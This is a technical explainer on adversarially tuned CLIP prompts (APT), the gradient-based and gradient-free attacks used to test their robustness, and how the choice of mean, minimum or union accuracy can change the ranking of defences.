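# Testing adversarially tuned CLIP prompts with several attacks: average robustness, spread across attack families, and the ranking of defences

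## CLIP, adversarially tuned prompts, and the attacks used to test them

OpenAI released CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text, in 2021. To classify a picture, a user gives CLIP one short text per class, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and takes the class whose prompt matches the picture best. CLIP classifies ordinary pictures well but does very badly on pictures altered to fool it, even when the alteration is too small to see. Adversarial prompt tuning is a defence that learns new prompts from altered pictures and leaves the network unchanged.

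The protection a tuned prompt gives is hard to state in one number because it varies with the attack. Researchers measure it as the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (CVPR 2024), Li, Guan and colleagues tuned prompts with which the classifier labelled 42.8% of test images correctly under the mildest of four attacks and 22.5% under the harshest. Their method, APT, is the main example in what follows.

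### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. They trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned images. For each batch, training raised the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowered it between that image and the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

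Classification reuses this skill. Write $f(x)$ for the vector of image $x$ and $g(t_j)$ for the vector of the prompt for class $j$. The score of class $j$, its logit, is

$$z_j = s \cdot \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_j)\big),$$

and the softmax function turns the scores of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}.$$

CLIP's answer is the class with the highest probability. CLIP learned the multiplier $s$ in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. In *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the logit is 100 times the cosine. A multiplier that large turns small differences in angle into large differences in probability. If the dog prompt has a cosine of 0.28 with the picture and the cat prompt 0.25, the logits are 28 and 25, and "dog" gets about twenty times the probability of "cat".

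Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Changing the words of a prompt therefore changes the classifier but not the image encoder. On unattacked images from ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

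### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly puts an image $x$ in class $y$, an adversarial example is another valid image $x'$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ but that the classifier puts in a different class.

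Most work on CLIP measures perturbations with the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 4/255$ lets an attacker move every value up or down by at most four levels. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes over the whole image, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

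Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a given attack has altered them. A better attack might succeed where this one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true figure. A high number can mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and much of the research on attacks is about distinguishing the two.

Without a defence, CLIP retains little accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports results for a ten-step attack with a budget of only 1/255. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, and from 83.9% to 0.7% on Food101. Accuracy under attack is highest on Caltech101, whose objects are easy to tell apart, at 14.7%.

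### Tuning a prompt on attacked images

Li and colleagues started from the observation that a prompt's wording affects robust accuracy. Averaged over 11 datasets, robust accuracy was 8.53% when the prompt was a string of random letters followed by the class name, and 10.55% when it was "this is a photo of a [CLASS]". Neither prompt was written to resist attacks, so a prompt trained for that purpose might improve accuracy further.

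APT replaces the words around the class name with learnable context vectors. CLIP's text encoder represents each word as a vector of 512 numbers before processing it, and APT puts $M$ free vectors of that size in front of the vector for the class name:

$$t_j = (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_j).$$

The vectors need not correspond to real words. Li and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to a prompt tuned on ImageNet and found "optimizing", "dent" and "daisies" among them.

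Training solves a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(x+\delta,\, t(v),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In the bracketed term, an attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the loss $L$, while the defender picks the context vectors $v$ that minimise the resulting loss on average. The loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an adversarial training objective of the same form, but minimises over all the weights of a network, whereas APT minimises over a few context vectors.

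One round of training goes as follows.

1. Join the current context vectors to every class name and run the text encoder, which gives one vector per class.
2. For each of the 32 images in the batch, begin with a random change inside the budget and take three attack steps of size $2\epsilon/3$, each in the direction that raises the loss against the current prompt.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images.
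4. Shift the context vectors slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Both encoders stay fixed.

The prompt is different in the next round, so the attack starts again from scratch. Repeating the attack takes the most compute, since every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the image encoder. Li and colleagues tried a variant that needs less compute because it attacks each image once, against "a photo of a [CLASS]", and reuses the result throughout training. With 16 training images per class and $\epsilon = 4/255$, it reached a robust accuracy of 12.3%, compared with 20.2% for fresh attacks and 10.3% for the hand-engineered prompt without tuning. Most of APT's benefit thus disappears when the attacked images are not updated as the prompt changes. Another variant, which needs more compute, perturbed the prompt along with the image during training and added almost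 nothing (20.25% at its best setting, against 20.19%).

For testing, Li and colleagues used the same attack with 100 steps of size $\epsilon/4$, aimed at the tuned prompt. This is considerably more thorough than the training attack, whose three steps of $2\epsilon/3$ add up to $2\epsilon$, just enough to move a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other. A hundred steps of $\epsilon/4$ leave ample room to change direction. Other attacks are still needed because the test attack uses the same loss and the same kind of search as the training attack, so a good score could in principle reflect a prompt that has adapted to this one procedure.

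APT comes in two versions. In the unified version, all classes share one context, which has 8,192 parameters when it consists of 16 vectors. In the class-specific version, each class has its own context, for a total of about 8.2 million parameters on ImageNet. The class-specific version needs more data. At $\epsilon = 4/255$ with one training image per class, the shared context reached a robust accuracy of 11.4% and the class-specific one 8.1%, below the hand-engineered prompt. With all the training data (100 images per class for ImageNet), the order reversed, with 24.8% for the shared context and 27.0% for the class-specific one. Only the shared context can be used on a dataset with new classes, because the class-specific version has no context for a class absent from training. The choice of version and the amount of training data can change the ranking of defences even when the attack stays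 the same, so a comparison that lists only "APT" is incomplete.

### The robust backbone

All these figures come from a CLIP model whose image encoder had already been adversarially trained. Li and colleagues report that, with the ordinary encoder, APT did not improve on the hand-engineered prompt and training sometimes collapsed.

The robust backbone they used is TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from Mao, Geng and colleagues' *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). TeCoA attacks the training images, then adjusts the encoder to move each attacked image's vector back towards the text vector of its true class. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) explains that this fine-tuning uses one dataset and that the robustness carries over to others without further training. Mao and colleagues measured an average gain of more than 31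 points in robust accuracy over plain CLIP across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

The gain in robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). In Fu and Zhang's table, TeCoA raises robust accuracy on Oxford Pets from 1.0% to 38.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 87.4% to 62.1%. The trade-off is much worse on Food101, where TeCoA gains 13.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 53.9 points of clean accuracy.

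Li and colleagues attribute APT's dependence on the backbone to the small number of values it can adjust. A more specific reason may be geometric. A prompt determines only where the class vectors lie. If changing pixels by four brightness levels can move the image vector almost anywhere, no arrangement of class vectors will keep it nearest to the right one. The encoder has to limit that movement first, so that the prompt can place the class vectors where they work best within the limit.

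The robust accuracy of a tuned prompt therefore depends on both the prompt and the backbone, so the fair baseline is a hand-engineered prompt on the same backbone. ImageNet is a special case because TeCoA had trained the encoder with exactly such a prompt on the full training set. There, the shared context improved robust accuracy by 1.9 points with 16 images per class, compared with an average of 9.9 points over the 11 datasets.

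Prompts can be applied to images as well as text. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixel values that the defender adds to every input image. Two-sided methods tune a text prompt and an image-side prompt together. TAPT does this anew for each test image. The main text-only alternative to APT is AdvPT, from *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023), which aligns learnable text prompts with the vectors of attacked images.

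### PGD and TPGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the attack inside APT's training loop and the most common test of the result. Mądry and colleagues write its update as

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. When the loss is cross-entropy, these steps lower the probability of the true class. In CLIP, the gradient is computed from the class scores back through the image encoder to the pixels. The prompts affect it through the class vectors, so an attacker with the wrong prompt computes the gradient of a somewhat different classifier.

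Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They based this on restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and finding that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Their experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

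Croce and Hein found exceptions and traced them to two features of the standard attack. One is the fixed step size: the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a larger number of steps is no guarantee of a stronger attack. The other is cross-entropy itself. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms of the gradient shrink. Once they are small enough, the computer rounds them to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which the classifier can still be made to err but the gradient no longer shows how.

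Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, turned PGD from a nearly useless test into a far more accurate one. Without the rescaling, even their improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, left the model with a robust accuracy of 79.7%, while their full set of attacks brought it down to 40.2%. CLIP multiplies its cosines by up to 100, so it could in principle have the same problem. At a scale of 100, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 10 in the logits, and the runner-up then has about 1/22,000 of the winner's probability. A classifier on a robust backbone may rarely be that confident under attack, but a PGD score alone can't show whether it is.

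TPGD keeps PGD's loop and changes the objective. It comes from TRADES, an adversarial training method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. The attack makes no use of the true label. It maximises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on the altered one:

$$\max_{x'}\; \sum_{j} p_j(x)\, \log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')}.$$

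The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x' = x$, so the attack must start with a little random noise.

If the clean prediction puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, TPGD's objective is almost the same as cross-entropy. They differ when the prediction is spread out. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class, "dog", 40%, "cat" 35% and other animals the rest. An attack can increase the divergence by pushing the probabilities of "cat" and the others close to zero, which makes the classifier more confident in "dog". TPGD is therefore likely to leave more images correctly classified than PGD does. It is somewhat useful for checking that a defence has not adapted narrowly to cross-entropy, but much less useful for estimating the worst an attacker could do.

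### CW and the margin between classes

Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017, usually abbreviated CW, aims directly at the classifier's decision. Croce and Hein write its loss as

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the true one. The value is positive exactly when the classifier makes a mistake. For CLIP the same quantity is easy to picture, and *TIMA* (2024), which presents a method for hardening CLIP's encoders, uses it without the multiplier: the image's similarity to the most confusing class text minus its similarity to the correct one.

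The loss does not use probabilities, so its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. The attack also targets one rival class at a time, whereas the cross-entropy gradient weights all of them by their probabilities. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling of the logits could still make the attack fail through rounding, but this failure is harder to trigger.

They measured the effect of the choice of loss on 43 published models, most of which, unlike CLIP, classify small images without text. With the best of their standard PGD settings, average robust accuracy was 54.8% on cross-entropy and 50.4% on the CW loss. Replacing PGD's fixed steps with their self-adjusting search, while keeping cross-entropy, lowered the average only from 54.8% to 54.0%. On these models, changing the loss therefore lowered the average about five times as much as improving the search did.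 Anyone with time for only two attacks would do better to vary the loss than to run PGD for longer.

The name "CW" covers two procedures. Carlini and Wagner's original attack can look for the smallest change, in $\ell_2$ distance, that produces an error. Croce and Hein instead run PGD with the CW loss and a fixed budget. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested CLIP with PGD and AutoAttack under the per-pixel limit and with CW under $\ell_2$. In a suite like theirs, a gap between PGD and CW results mixes the effects of the loss and the distance measure. Li and colleagues list their CW result at $\epsilon = 4/255$ next to their other results, so their comparison is closer to a comparison of losses.

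### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because attacks fail for different reasons on different defences. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, which removes both the need for tuning and the risk of tuning badly.

**APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatically adjusted step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and uses momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous one. Checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of its 100 iterations, then more often. At each checkpoint, if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last one raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stalled, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

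**APGD with the DLR loss** uses the same search with a different objective, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin from the CW loss. Dividing it by another difference of logits cancels any constant that multiplies them all, so a defence cannot weaken the attack by rescaling its scores. AutoAttack runs a targeted form, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten classes, that takes in every possible mistake. On ImageNet it leaves 990 wrong classes without an attack of their own.

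**FAB** looks for the smallest change to an image that causes any error, whereas PGD and its relatives look for an error within a fixed budget. FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a flat surface and moves the image towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within the budget.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps a change if it helps the attack, using up to 5,000 queries. The main reason for including this attack is that hiding or distorting gradients gives no protection against it.

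AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one of its four attacks breaks it. Its score is therefore a union accuracy, the share of images that survive all four attacks. This share cannot be higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is often lower. For one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tables, robust accuracy was 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under the four attacks separately, and 29.4% under AutoAttack as a whole. The 1.8-point difference between 31.2% and 29.4% comes from images that FAB, the strongest of the four attacks here, failed to break but another attack broke. Averaging an AutoAttack score with a PGD score therefore combines a worst case over four attacks with the result of a single attack.

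The case for testing with several attacks rests on a large re-evaluation of defences. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic defences, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten points. Its component attacks also failed on very different models. At worst, APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best attack on the same model, Square 70 points and FAB 59, while APGD with the DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind. These models are mostly small-image classifiers from before CLIP, and they include several defences that broke completely, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to tuned prompts, though the reason for using diverse attacks still applies.

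Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and say it is not the ultimate attack. It uses the same settings for every model, so it is not an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. They had to modify it for randomised defences, dropping FAB and averaging 20 gradients at every APGD step.

Papers on CLIP also vary in how fully they run AutoAttack. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al., 2024) used only its two APGD attacks. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet test images because the full test set required too much computation. The combination of PGD, CW and AutoAttack has nonetheless become customary, and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) still uses it.

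Tests of tuned prompts also use DI and transfer attacks. DI ("diverse inputs"), Xie and colleagues' variant of the iterative gradient attack, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient so that the altered image depends less on one model's peculiarities. A transfer attack creates altered images using a substitute, such as another model or another prompt, and then tries them on the real target.

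### What counts as an attack family

Papers often say that a defence is robust to several families of attack. "Family" has at least four meanings, one for each of the last four columns below.

| Attack | Objective | Search | Access | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Raise cross-entropy | Gradient steps of fixed size | Weights and label | Usually per pixel |
| TPGD | Raise divergence from the clean prediction | Gradient steps of fixed size | Weights, no label | Usually per pixel |
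| CW | Raise the margin of the strongest wrong class | Gradient steps, or a search for the smallest change | Weights and label | Per pixel or $\ell_2$ |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Raise cross-entropy | Self-adjusting gradient steps | Weights and label | Per pixel or $\ell_2$ |
| APGD, DLR | Raise the rescaled margin | Self-adjusting gradient steps | Weights and label | Per pixel or $\ell_2$ |
| FAB | Shrink the change that causes an error | Moves towards an approximate boundary | Weights and label | Per pixel or $\ell_2$ |
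| Square | Raise the margin of the strongest wrong class | Random changes | Scores and label | Per pixel or $\ell_2$ |

If attacks are grouped by objective, PGD belongs with the cross-entropy version of APGD, and CW is close to APGD with the DLR loss. If they are grouped by search method, the two APGD attacks belong together and Square is in its own group. Mądry and colleagues group attacks by the attacker's access. They put all attacks that use the target's gradients in one class, first-order attacks, which excludes transfer attacks because the attacker doesn't have those gradients. White-box attacks on tuned prompts can be divided further, since an attacker may have CLIP's weights but not the tuned prompt.

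The kind of change made to the image is the broadest of the four meanings. Takahashi and colleagues used PGD both to alter the whole image slightly and to alter a small square without trying to keep the change subtle. Both attacks use the same search method and have the same access to the model, but there is no particular reason to expect a defence against faint noise across the whole image to work against a conspicuous patch.

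For the same measurements, the spread across families can depend heavily on how the attacks are grouped. Croce and Hein's tables include a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.3%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 40.0%, APGD with the DLR loss to 32.3%, and Square to 20.4%, while FAB did not break any images. If each attack is its own family, the spread is 58.8 points. If the attacks are instead grouped into gradient-based and gradient-free families, the three gradient-based results average 50.5%, which is 30.1 points above Square. Using the lowest of the three instead reduces the gap to 11.9 points.

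Li and colleagues tested APT with PGD, TPGD, CW and AutoAttack. These attacks have varied objectives but differ less in the model access they require, because only Square, a part of AutoAttack, works without gradients, and its result is not reported separately. All four attacks use the same budget of 4/255, and none adds a patch or makes any other conspicuous change, so the results don't show how robustness varies across kinds of image change.

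## The arithmetic of combining several attack results

Testing a defence with several attacks gives one robust accuracy per attack, and researchers usually combine these into a single score to rank defences. Different common scoring methods can rank the same two defences in opposite orders. The arithmetic is the same for a tuned prompt as for any other classifier, and most of the published examples below involve classifiers of small images.

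### Means, minimums and unions

Suppose a researcher runs $m$ attacks on each of $n$ test images. Let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $i$ correctly after attack $k$, and 0 if it does not. The robust accuracy under attack $k$ is then

$$a_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ik}.$$

Mean robust accuracy gives every attack the same weight. A weighted mean lets the weights $w_k$ differ, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1:

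$$\bar a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k, \qquad \bar a_w = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, a_k.$$

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), for instance, reports robust accuracy as a weighted mean.

Two other scores describe a worst case. The lowest single-attack accuracy $L$ is the smallest of the $a_k$, and union accuracy $U$ is the share of images that survive every attack:

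$$L = \min_k a_k, \qquad U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_k s_{ik}.$$

Both formulas average over images and take a minimum over attacks, but in opposite order. $L$ averages over the images first and then takes the result of the most damaging attack, while $U$ takes the result of the most damaging attack on each image and then averages. Computing $U$ therefore requires the results for each image, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

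The meaning of "union" varies between papers, so it needs checking before anyone compares scores. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses it in the sense above, for images that survive attacks under all three of the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ distance measures, where $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of two AutoAttack accuracies, one under $\ell_\infty$ and one under $\ell_2$. This average can be well above the share of images that survive both attacks.

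### The attacker behind each score

The plain mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks an attack uniformly at random for each image and never learns which attacks work. A weighted mean allows unequal probabilities, but the defender has to know them. That could suit a company with good records of past attacks and some reason to expect the same mix in future. Neither mean is a good model of someone deliberately trying to fool a classifier, who would probably favour the attacks that work.

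In *New CleverHans Feature*, a short report on an attack software library, Goodfellow (2018) illustrates the problem with averaging using invented error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The mean robust accuracy would be 62.3%, but an attacker who chose the third attack would succeed 99% of the time. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) find the average useful for studying trade-offs between kinds of perturbation but do not consider it the most appropriate measure for security.

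The lowest single-attack accuracy is the accuracy against an attacker who finds the attack that does the most damage overall and uses it on every image. Union accuracy is the accuracy against one who runs every attack on every image and submits whichever version fools the classifier. Goodfellow calls this attack bundling and argues that it should replace the usual table of error rates as the measure of a defence's strength. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends taking the worst result for each image. The table of error rates is still useful for diagnosis, since a defence that resists gradient attacks but fails under transfer attacks probably has masked gradients.

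Bundling works only if the attacker can check an attempt before committing to it. This is easy with a private copy of the classifier, but harder if the attacker sees the image only at the last moment or the service bans accounts for suspicious queries. Checks can also be unreliable. If the classifier has a random component, an attempt that worked once may fail when repeated. If the attacker has CLIP's weights but not the tuned prompt, success against a substitute prompt does not guarantee success against the real one. When checking is difficult or unreliable, the union can overstate what the attacker would achieve with the suite.

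The union can also understate the danger because it covers only the attacks in the suite, each applied alone. A composed attack makes several kinds of change to one image. Tramèr and Boneh divided a single budget between two kinds, allotting a fraction $\beta$ to one and $1-\beta$ to the other. They proved that against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of $\ell_p$ noise is no stronger than the union, but mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with a small rotation and shift can be. Their experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. Mixing noise with rotation lowered accuracy from 83.8% under the union to 62.6% on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

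The order of the changes can matter too. The attack in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) searches for the most damaging order as well as the strength of each change, and *CARBEN* (2022) is a benchmark built on such sequences. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that attackers keep discovering new kinds of change and never forget the old ones, so the set that a defence has to withstand only grows. A union accuracy is therefore provisional, even when the researcher has run every attack in the suite perfectly.

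### How far apart the scores can be

For any defence and any suite,

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{k}(1-a_k)\Big) \;\le\; U \;\le\; L \;\le\; \bar a.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because an average, weighted or unweighted, cannot be below the smallest number in it. The middle inequality holds because every image classified correctly under all the attacks is also classified correctly under the most damaging one. Union accuracy therefore cannot exceed the lowest individual accuracy, as *S2O* (2026) notes.

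The left-hand inequality comes from counting failures. Attack $k$ breaks a share $1-a_k$ of the images. Adding these shares counts an image once for every attack that breaks it, so the sum is at least $1-U$, the share broken by one or more attacks. Rearranging gives $U \ge 1-\sum_k(1-a_k)$, and $U$ cannot be negative because it is a share of images.

For one MNIST defence that Croce and Hein tested, accuracies under AutoAttack's four components were 95.32%, 94.88%, 96.84% and 93.97%, with a mean of 95.25%. The error rates add up to 18.99%, so the share of inputs classified correctly under all four attacks must be at least 81.01%, and it cannot exceed the lowest single accuracy, 93.97%. The measured share was 93.96%.

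$U$ equals $L$ when the most damaging attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks. $U$ falls to the lower limit when no two attacks break the same image. Goodfellow gives an extreme case with as many attacks as images, in which each attack breaks only one image, different for each attack. With 100 images, the classifier has 99% accuracy under every attack and a union accuracy of zero.

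Real gaps are much smaller. Across the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack, accuracy on the union was never more than 2.2 points below the lowest single accuracy. All four components use the same distance measure and budget, which probably helps keep the gap small. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined attacks under three distance measures and found wider gaps. One of their MNIST classifiers scored 51.0% under $\ell_\infty$, 61.9% under $\ell_2$ and 52.6% under $\ell_1$, but only 42.1% on the union. The lowest single accuracy may be a fair substitute for the union when the attacks are closely related, but not when they change images in different ways.

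Mean robustness can be much higher than worst-case robustness. For ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that average robustness over several distance measures was 11.2 points above the worst case.

For tuned prompts, the lower limit is usually uninformative because it is zero once the error rates add up to more than 100%. APT's accuracies of 22.5% to 42.8% are low enough to put the total far above that. A table of separate accuracies then shows only that the union accuracy is between zero and the lowest figure in the table.

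Averaging over datasets creates another gap of the same kind. Let $a_{dk}$ be the robust accuracy on dataset $d$ under attack $k$, with $D$ datasets in all. Then

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\min_k a_{dk} \;\le\; \min_k \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} a_{dk}.$$

For any attack $k$, the lowest accuracy across attacks on each dataset is no higher than the accuracy under $k$, so the average of the lowest accuracies is no higher than the average accuracy under $k$. In particular, this holds for the attack with the lowest average.

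Suppose PGD leaves 30% accuracy on a set of pet photographs and 40% on a set of satellite images, while CW leaves 40% on the pets and 30% on the satellite images. Each attack averages 35% over the two datasets, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each dataset leaves 30% on both. Papers on tuned prompts often print only averages over datasets (Li and colleagues used 11). The lowest average in such a table is an upper limit on the average accuracy this attacker would leave, and the two are equal only when one attack is the most damaging on every dataset.

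### Near-copies of an attack

The mean depends on how many attacks of each kind the suite contains. In an invented example, defence C scores 20% under a strong attack and 60% under a weak one, while defence D scores 26% and 50%. C has the higher mean, 40% to 38%.

Now suppose the researcher adds a near-copy of the strong attack, perhaps the same procedure with a few more steps, and each defence scores the same on it as on the original. C's mean becomes $(20+20+60)/3 = 33.3$ and D's becomes $(26+26+50)/3 = 34.0$, so D now leads. The new attack adds almost no information, but it raises the strong attack's share of the weight from one half to two thirds. With weight $w$ on the strong attack, C scores $60-40w$ and D scores $50-24w$, so D leads once $w$ exceeds 62.5%.

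A test suite can unintentionally include attacks that are nearly the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against running near-duplicates such as PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which differ only in PGD's random first step. The usual combination of PGD, CW and AutoAttack also has some repetition, because AutoAttack already includes attacks on cross-entropy and on the margin between classes.

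Adding an exact copy of an attack has no effect on the lowest single-attack accuracy or the union, and a near-copy can lower them slightly but never raise them. In the example, D leads on the lowest accuracy, 26 to 20, with or without the copy. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to assemble suites. Its procedure repeatedly gives more computing time to whichever attack most improves the image-by-image worst case for the time spent, so a redundant attack gets little. The limit was 1,000 passes through the model per run, but the procedure gave some attacks only 100 or 200.

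A researcher who wants to keep the mean can average within each attack family first and then across families. This restores C's lead of 40 to 38, but the result depends on how the researcher groups the attacks into families.

### When winning under every attack is not enough

If defence F is more accurate than defence G under every attack, F has the higher weighted mean for any choice of non-negative weights, because $w_k a_k$ is at least as large for F as for G for every $k$, and strictly larger wherever the weight is positive. F's lowest single-attack accuracy is also higher than G's, because G is less accurate than F even under the attack that is worst for F. If each defence is more accurate than the other under at least one attack, the ranking depends on the weights, since putting all the weight on one of those attacks favours the defence that does better under it.

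The rule does not extend to the union. Suppose defence A scores 80% under each of two attacks, and B scores 75% under each. Of 100 images, A fails on images 1 to 20 under one attack and on images 21 to 40 under the other, while B fails on images 1 to 25 under both. A leads by five points under each attack, but B leads by 15 points on the union, because B withstands both attacks on 75 images and A on only 60.

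The same reversal appears in Croce and Hein's results, on a much smaller scale. Zhang and Xu's (2020) CIFAR-10 defence was more accurate than Zhang and Wang's (2019) under each of AutoAttack's four attacks, but on the union it scored 36.45% against 36.64% for the older defence. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so this gap is too small to show that the older defence is stronger. The case does show that the reversal can occur in real results, even when one defence leads by about seven points under two of the attacks.

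The mean and the union can disagree far more than this. Another CIFAR-10 defence, from Wang and Zhang (2019), had accuracies of 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8% under the four components, an average of 48.8%. The older adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had accuracies of 44.8%, 44.3%, 44.8% and 53.1%, an average of 46.7%. Wang and Zhang's defence is two points ahead on the mean, but its union accuracy is 26.9%, against 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

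A table of single-attack accuracies can settle the union ranking only when the lower limit for F, $1-\sum_k(1-a_k)$, exceeds G's lowest accuracy. Tuned prompts make too many errors under attack for this to happen, so ranking them requires image-by-image results.

### Dividing by the best attainable accuracy

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, which affects every score so far. If no known model does better than random guessing under one attack in a ten-class suite, every defence will have a union accuracy of about 10% or less, however well it resists the other attacks. An easy attack can instead dominate a comparison of means, because defences may differ by many percentage points under it.

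In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored each defence against an attack by adding its accuracies at six perturbation sizes and dividing by the corresponding sum for models adversarially trained against that attack. They warned that including too many or too few sizes in some range can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark with many kinds of perturbation, divide separately for every attack and size. Let $a_k^*$ be the best accuracy that any model of the permitted kind can attain under attack $k$. Their competitiveness ratio has an average and a worst-case version:

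$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\sum_k w_k\,\frac{a_k}{a_k^*}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\,\min_k \frac{a_k}{a_k^*}.$$

A ratio of 100 means the defence does as well under an attack as the best model for that attack. The correction can change the ranking. Suppose the best attainable accuracy is 30% under the strong attack in the earlier example and 80% under the weak one. With equal weights, C and D score as follows.

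| Score | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean robust accuracy | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Lowest single-attack accuracy | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| Competitiveness ratio, average | 70.8 | 74.6 |
| Competitiveness ratio, worst case | 66.7 | 62.5 |

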